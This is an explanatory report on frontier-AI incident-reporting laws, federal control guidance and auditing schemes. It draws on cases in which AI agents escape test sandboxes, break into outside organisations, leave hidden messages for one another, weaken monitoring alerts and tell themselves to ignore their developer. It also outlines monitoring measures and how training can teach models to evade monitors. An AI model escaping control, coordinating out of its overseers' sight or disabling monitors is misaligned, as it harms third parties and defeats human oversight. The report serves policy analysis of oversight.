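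### What the laws require

The state laws share a template. It comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. The law applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later retraining. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of four things:

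- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in an evaluation designed to provoke this.

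A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four-part definition. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, whose definitions are close to those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The European rules come from the EU's AI Act of 2024 and a voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, that most of the largest developers signed.

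| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" |
| What | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents |
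| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Incidents before release | Covered | Covered | Apparently covered | Unclear |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

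Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes where reports go in Illinois, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the law's dates and penalties. The European code allows two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

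The American fines are small for the companies concerned. A developer with revenue of $10 billion a year would risk 0.01 per cent of it for a first violation in any of the three states, compared with 3 per cent in Europe. California and New York can fine only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents, but neither state's law sets a penalty if they don't.

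### When the clock starts

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 an engineer sees in the logs that an agent has probably escaped from a test, disabled a hospital's computers and caused an injury to a patient. New York gives the company 72 hours from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, so it must report by Thursday 4 March. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, or until 16 March. But if the company investigates for three weeks before concluding that its agent was responsible, it can argue that it discovered the incident only on 22 March and has until 6 April. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's shorter deadline a marked departure from California's law, but the difference in when the two periods begin may matter as much as the difference in their length.

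If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

None of these deadlines starts running when the event happens. The 72 days it took to notice the false tip to the Philadelphia police would not have broken a deadline in any of the three states. The laws of California and New York also don't require a company to tell the victim, so in the example, the company could meet every deadline without telling the hospital who had attacked it.

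### What the states learn when nothing has gone wrong

Large developers must also publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. Companies once adopted such policies voluntarily, but they can now be fined for breaking their own rules, which also gives them a reason to write vague ones. The frameworks don't specify an acceptable probability of disaster, and the state laws don't require developers to include one.

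A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model before or when releasing it. A large developer must also summarise its risk assessments in the report and say how far outside evaluators took part. Nobody has to approve the report. Giving a model to an outsider mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as release, so a company can send an unreleased model to a testing partner, as Anthropic did before its models broke into three organisations, without publishing anything first.

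States learn about earlier stages mainly from large developers, which must send them a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. By default, these summaries are due every three months. In California, a developer may choose another reasonable schedule and inform the state, but in New York the state office must agree to it. The summaries are confidential.

New York comes closest to requiring a licence. From 2027, large developers will need a current disclosure statement to develop, release or operate a frontier model even partly in the state. The statement gives the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts but not its planned tests, and the office doesn't judge whether those tests are safe. More usefully, developers must share the office's running costs, so it won't depend entirely on the state budget.

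Outsiders will see very little of what California and New York receive. Both states exempt incident reports from public records requests. California will share its reports with legislators and the governor, but even those copies may omit what companies call trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). California must produce an annual summary without names from 2027, and New York must do so from 2028. There are so few large developers that readers could still identify them without names, so officials may leave out most of the details too.

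### The Hugging Face breach under each definition

An ordinary reader would call the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents a serious incident in an AI test. Of the three state laws, only California's was in force in July 2026, and it may not have required a report.

| Part of the state definition | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Theft of, or tampering with, a frontier model's weights that causes death or injury | No reported death or injury |
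| Harm from a catastrophic risk | An unsupervised cyberattack, but far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported death or injury |
| Deception of the developer to defeat controls or monitoring | Arguable |

The last part raises three questions. The agents exploited flaws in a server and left messages for one another, and it isn't obvious that this amounts to deceiving OpenAI. They did it during an evaluation, but the exception for evaluations may not apply, because the test was designed to make them find software flaws, not defeat OpenAI's own controls. Finally, their behaviour would have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would have made these judgements first, and the public can't use a records request to find out whether it filed a report.

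OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, so if the definition did apply, it had 15 days to report, until 4 August. New York's rule would have given it until 23 July. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public the next day, so a legal duty would hardly have sped up the disclosure of this breach. A duty to report could have helped in May, when the agents first got onto the internet and OpenAI told nobody outside the company, but the state definitions probably wouldn't have covered that incident, because no one was hurt then either.

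Two later disclosures fit the deception clause better. In one, an unreleased OpenAI model left itself instructions to ignore its developer. In the other, agents weakened alerts in October during ordinary coding tasks, not evaluations. A company could still argue that weakening alerts isn't deception, or that the case did not raise the risk of a catastrophe.

Whether European rules required a report is uncertain for different reasons. Under the AI Act, a serious incident must lead to a result such as a death, serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental rights. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, which seems to fit this incident, and the five-day deadline for reporting them would have passed on 25 July. But the Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the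 damage. However, the European Commission holds that the duties for the most capable models apply throughout a model's life, starting with its main training run. OpenAI's case for not reporting would also have been weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

Other American laws cover only certain kinds of incident. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but OpenAI was not listed. All 50 states require notice when certain personal information leaks. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, could act if a company misled people about the safety of its systems. As CNA points out, a company that sees alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if there was no data breach, effect on investors, harm to consumers or special rule for its industry.

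An employee may be the only remaining source of information for outside overseers. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Developers may not punish them for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An engineer who maintains a software server and finds strange notes on it would instead have to rely on California's older and more general whistleblower law.

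### Europe's rules for trials on people

The AI Act has detailed rules for a different kind of test. Article 60 applies when a company tries a high-risk system, such as software that sorts job applications or marks exams, on real people before putting it on the market.

Suppose a firm wants to try a program that ranks applicants at three employers. The firm must submit a test plan to the national authority. In most countries, the plan is approved by default if the authority does not reply within 30 days. The applicants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Qualified people must oversee the test, and the employers must be able to reverse or disregard the program's rankings. The trial may last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. If a serious incident occurs, the firm must report it and either fix the problem at once or, failing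 that, suspend or end the trial. Inspectors may visit unannounced.

These terms meet many of van de Poel's conditions for an acceptable experiment, including the autonomy conditions that AI trials usually fail. They work because the firm knows who the applicants are. OpenAI could not have asked Hugging Face for consent, because it did not expect its agents to go there. The Act defines real-world testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not cover an agent's escape from a closed test. A European company therefore needs a plan and signed consent forms to test a ranking system on 200 job applicants, but not to run a hacking test whose safety depends on a single server.

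Article 57 provides for regulatory sandboxes, which are programmes in which a company develops and tests a system under a public authority's supervision, following an agreed plan. They are different from the sealed computers, also called sandboxes, that OpenAI's agents escaped from. If the authority finds a significant risk that the company cannot reduce, it can suspend the testing or end the company's participation. A company that follows the plan in good faith does not face administrative fines, but it remains liable for any damage to others. The 2024 text gave each member country until August 2026 to have at least one sandbox.

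That combination is attractive for staged tests because the company gets some protection in exchange for letting an official watch the work and, if necessary, stop it. But participation is voluntary, and the scheme suits a start-up with a medical device better than a large developer running thousands of agents. The EU has also delayed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, through amendments that took effect in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

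### The American guidance of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in AI training and evaluation. They cover the stage at which the Hugging Face breach happened. The Vanguard USA quotes one of the agencies as saying the practices are aimed particularly at unreleased agents with reduced safeguards.

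Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system, a control incident originates with the AI system, as National Law Review explains, and it counts even if nobody was harmed. The agencies' examples go beyond hacking to include operating machinery without permission, contacting outsiders and making unauthorised payments.

By this definition, the Hugging Face breach was clearly a control incident, because OpenAI had told its agents to attack test software, not another company. The message board of May 2026 was probably one too, and the failed attack on the internal server a few days earlier looks like at least a near miss. The federal definition would therefore have covered these warning signs nine weeks before the breach, while the state definitions would not.

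The definition excludes anything an attacker directed, because developers need to know how often models depart from their tasks on their own, and including successful attacks would blur the count. The security executive writing in TechRadar objects that when an agent leaks someone's files, they are exposed whether or not an attacker directed it. Staff may also need weeks to find out whether an attacker was involved, so a company that waits for the answer before telling anyone will report late.

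Most of the advice assumes that an agent will look for a way out. Operators should:

- give agents only the access they need, and route any internet traffic through a monitored gateway;
- plant decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches them;
- keep monitors and logs where agents cannot reach them;
- shut down an agent automatically after a breach and pause similar ones;
- preserve the model and its logs for investigators.

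The agencies also want operators to test their own controls by having people and AI systems attack them, but to use AI only where an agent that exceeded its limits couldn't harm critical systems.

After an incident, work should resume only once staff have rebuilt the environment from versions they have checked, repaired or reported the flaws the agent used, and confirmed that the monitors and shutdown controls work. They should also have verified that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying what the agent did, and recorded the remaining risk. Senior leadership should also be satisfied with that risk before work resumes.

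If a developer trains a model by penalising it whenever the monitor catches it misbehaving, the model may learn to avoid the monitor rather than to behave well. The agencies therefore also ask for recovery procedures that neither reinforce what went wrong nor make it harder to detect.

This is the closest American AI practice has come to formal risk acceptance, but it is looser than the military version. One assessment can cover many runs, the company's own leaders decide, and no one representing outsiders can refuse the risk. Replaying the old incident can also miss new escape routes. In July, OpenAI closed the routes its agents had used, and the agents got out through a different one.

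The guidance does more for victims than the state laws do. It asks developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through on the way to its target, and to share timelines and transcripts with them. But it offers victims no advice. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test agents, and the executive in TechRadar notes that none of the affected organisations was doing either. He wants companies to keep their own access logs, because an agent may have tampered with the developer's.

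More federal guidance is coming. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may split its main incident manual into two parts, one on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and one on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST has set no deadlines for this work.

Congress could turn some of this into law. A bill in September 2026 would have required AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Another Senate proposal would let the Commerce Secretary demand evidence that companies were taking reasonable precautions. According to The Vanguard USA, a third bill would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents. The first bill would do the most to close the gap, because its reporting rule depends on what a model did, regardless of how many people it hurt. A federal law might also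 displace the state laws. SB 53 allows for this, and lets California accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own reporting rule if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent.

### Who pays the checker, and can the checker stop a test?

A reporting law depends on the company to notice and admit a problem, but outside reviewers can find problems that the company has missed or would rather not mention. Their usefulness depends on who pays them, what they are allowed to see and whether they can stop anything.

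| Check | Who pays | What it may see | Can it stop a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government testing centre | Taxpayers | Models that companies agree to share | No |
| Evaluators placed inside companies | Depends on the agreement | What the company agrees to show | Only if the company agrees |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Presumably the company | What the company agrees to show | It has no legal power to |
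| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | The company | What they need for the audit, under the law's access rules | No |
| The EU's AI Office | Taxpayers | Documents and, if necessary, the model itself | It can restrict a model on the market, but its power over earlier tests is unclear |

The government centre is part of NIST. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test models before release, and it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). Companies don't pay the centre, so it has no financial reason to please them. But it can test only what they send, and Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gold that it has far fewer staff and much less computing power than the companies. The failures of 2026 also occurred on the machines companies used to train their models, and testing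 a finished model reveals little about those machines.

Evaluators who work inside a company could see those machines. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers let such evaluators in, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. The pilot review of OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research uncovered new weaknesses, which suggests that the idea has value, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs. Boeing's experience with employees who acted for the FAA is a warning against letting a company control its inspectors' careers.

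An evaluator doesn't necessarily need the power to halt a run. One who can enter the building, read the logs and call a regulator without asking permission would be hard to ignore, as long as the regulator can act on the call. No American regulator can currently order an AI developer to stop a test the way the FDA can halt a drug trial. An evaluator who finds a serious danger can therefore only try to persuade the company or go public, which a confidentiality agreement may forbid.

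President Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. It gives board members a good reason to ask whether their company has appointed an auditor, but a company that appointed a lenient one would face no penalty.

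Illinois requires large developers to retain an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, which neither California nor New York requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law also has rules on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The developer still chooses the auditor, much as a drug company can choose its ethics board.

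An audit can also check compliance correctly and still miss the danger. If a company's framework says that it will "sufficiently minimize" a risk, the auditor can confirm that the required people held the required meetings, but has no number to check the result against. Problems can also arise between audits. An auditor who visited OpenAI in April 2026 would have found none of the trouble that began in May, and the next visit would have come nine months too late to help Hugging Face.

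Miles Brundage and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that publishing more documents can't be enough, because many details of a company's security are properly confidential and only experts can interpret them. They propose instead that auditors get deep, secure access to private information and check the company's claims against it. Their four assurance levels range from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

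The scale is useful because two companies can otherwise both claim to be "audited" after very different inspections. With it, a buyer or a regulator could ask for a specific level. Only the continuous end of the scale would have helped much in the events of 2026, and it is also the most expensive and intrusive. It needs auditors who understand the systems well enough to notice an innocent-looking message on a software server, and most people with that skill work for the developers.

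Of these schemes, only those funded by taxpayers fully separate the checker's income from the company. A levy like New York's could also do this if developers paid into a common fund and a public office chose the evaluators, since no company could then dismiss a critical one. The office would also be the natural place for an evaluator to report a danger, though New York's law gives its office no power to halt a test it thinks unsafe.

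### Should reporting be compulsory?

Developers already share some information voluntarily through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Slides from NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), prepared for a workshop that May, describe the information shared as covering weaknesses in models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities. An agent that breaks out of its developer's own test doesn't clearly belong in any of these categories. The slides distinguish this ongoing exchange from incident reporting, which means formally notifying an authority within a set time.

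The events of 2026 are a fairly strong argument against relying on developers' goodwill alone. Like OpenAI, Google was slow, taking about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May, TechRadar reports. An executive writing in TechRadar counts more than 80 cases, far more than developers had announced. His tally is unofficial, but OpenAI's own notices to more than 100 organisations make it easy to believe.

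Opponents of compulsory reporting have practical objections. The workshop slides warn against deadlines too short for a thorough analysis, and against arrangements in which sharing information accidentally triggers a legal duty. The objection to deadlines is easier to answer, because New York and California both let a company amend its report later, so the first notice can be short and partly wrong. But if a developer warns its rivals about an escape route and the warning proves that it had "discovered" an incident, its lawyers may tell it to stop sending warnings.

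According to the slides, a duty to report also cannot replace the ability to respond, and the unused warnings before the collision near Reagan National Airport support this. A state emergency office that receives a technical report on an agent's escape will need someone who can tell whether other developers have the same flaw, and a way to warn them. California's law requires its office to review the reports, but does not require anyone to pass lessons on to other companies.

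A frank report can become evidence against its author. The state laws exempt reports from public records requests, but that exemption doesn't by itself keep them out of a lawsuit. National Law Review expects the federal definitions to appear in contracts, insurance forms and the documents that opponents demand in court. It notes that the guidance doesn't address legal privilege, and advises companies to consider running investigations under a lawyer's direction to keep the results confidential. This advice is sensible for each company but bad for the industry as a whole, because engineers writing for a lawyer will tend to leave out what they should have noticed, which is what other developers most need to read.

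In aviation, the FAA may not use a pilot's report to NASA against the pilot, but it may use the radar record. NIST is in a similar position to NASA because it can't fine AI developers. Under the October guidance, NIST and the NSA together receive voluntary reports of control incidents and near misses, but no law limits how others may use those reports. There are so few developers that removing names wouldn't protect them, so the protection would have to come from such a limit.

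Intrusions into outsiders' systems and near misses inside a company also call for different reporting rules. When an agent enters an outsider's system, the outsider's interest in knowing outweighs any argument about candour, so the company should have to send a first notice to the victim and an authority within days, even if the agent did no damage. Near misses are far more common, and their definition is much easier to stretch or narrow. If companies faced fines for failing to report any of them, they would probably either send many trivial notices or read "near miss" very narrowly. The nuclear industry's rule suggests requiring reports of a few specified kinds, such as an agent disabling a monitor or reaching the internet without permission, and protecting voluntary reports of the rest. A court could bar lawyers from quoting the engineers' analysis and still let a victim see the server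 logs of what the agent did.
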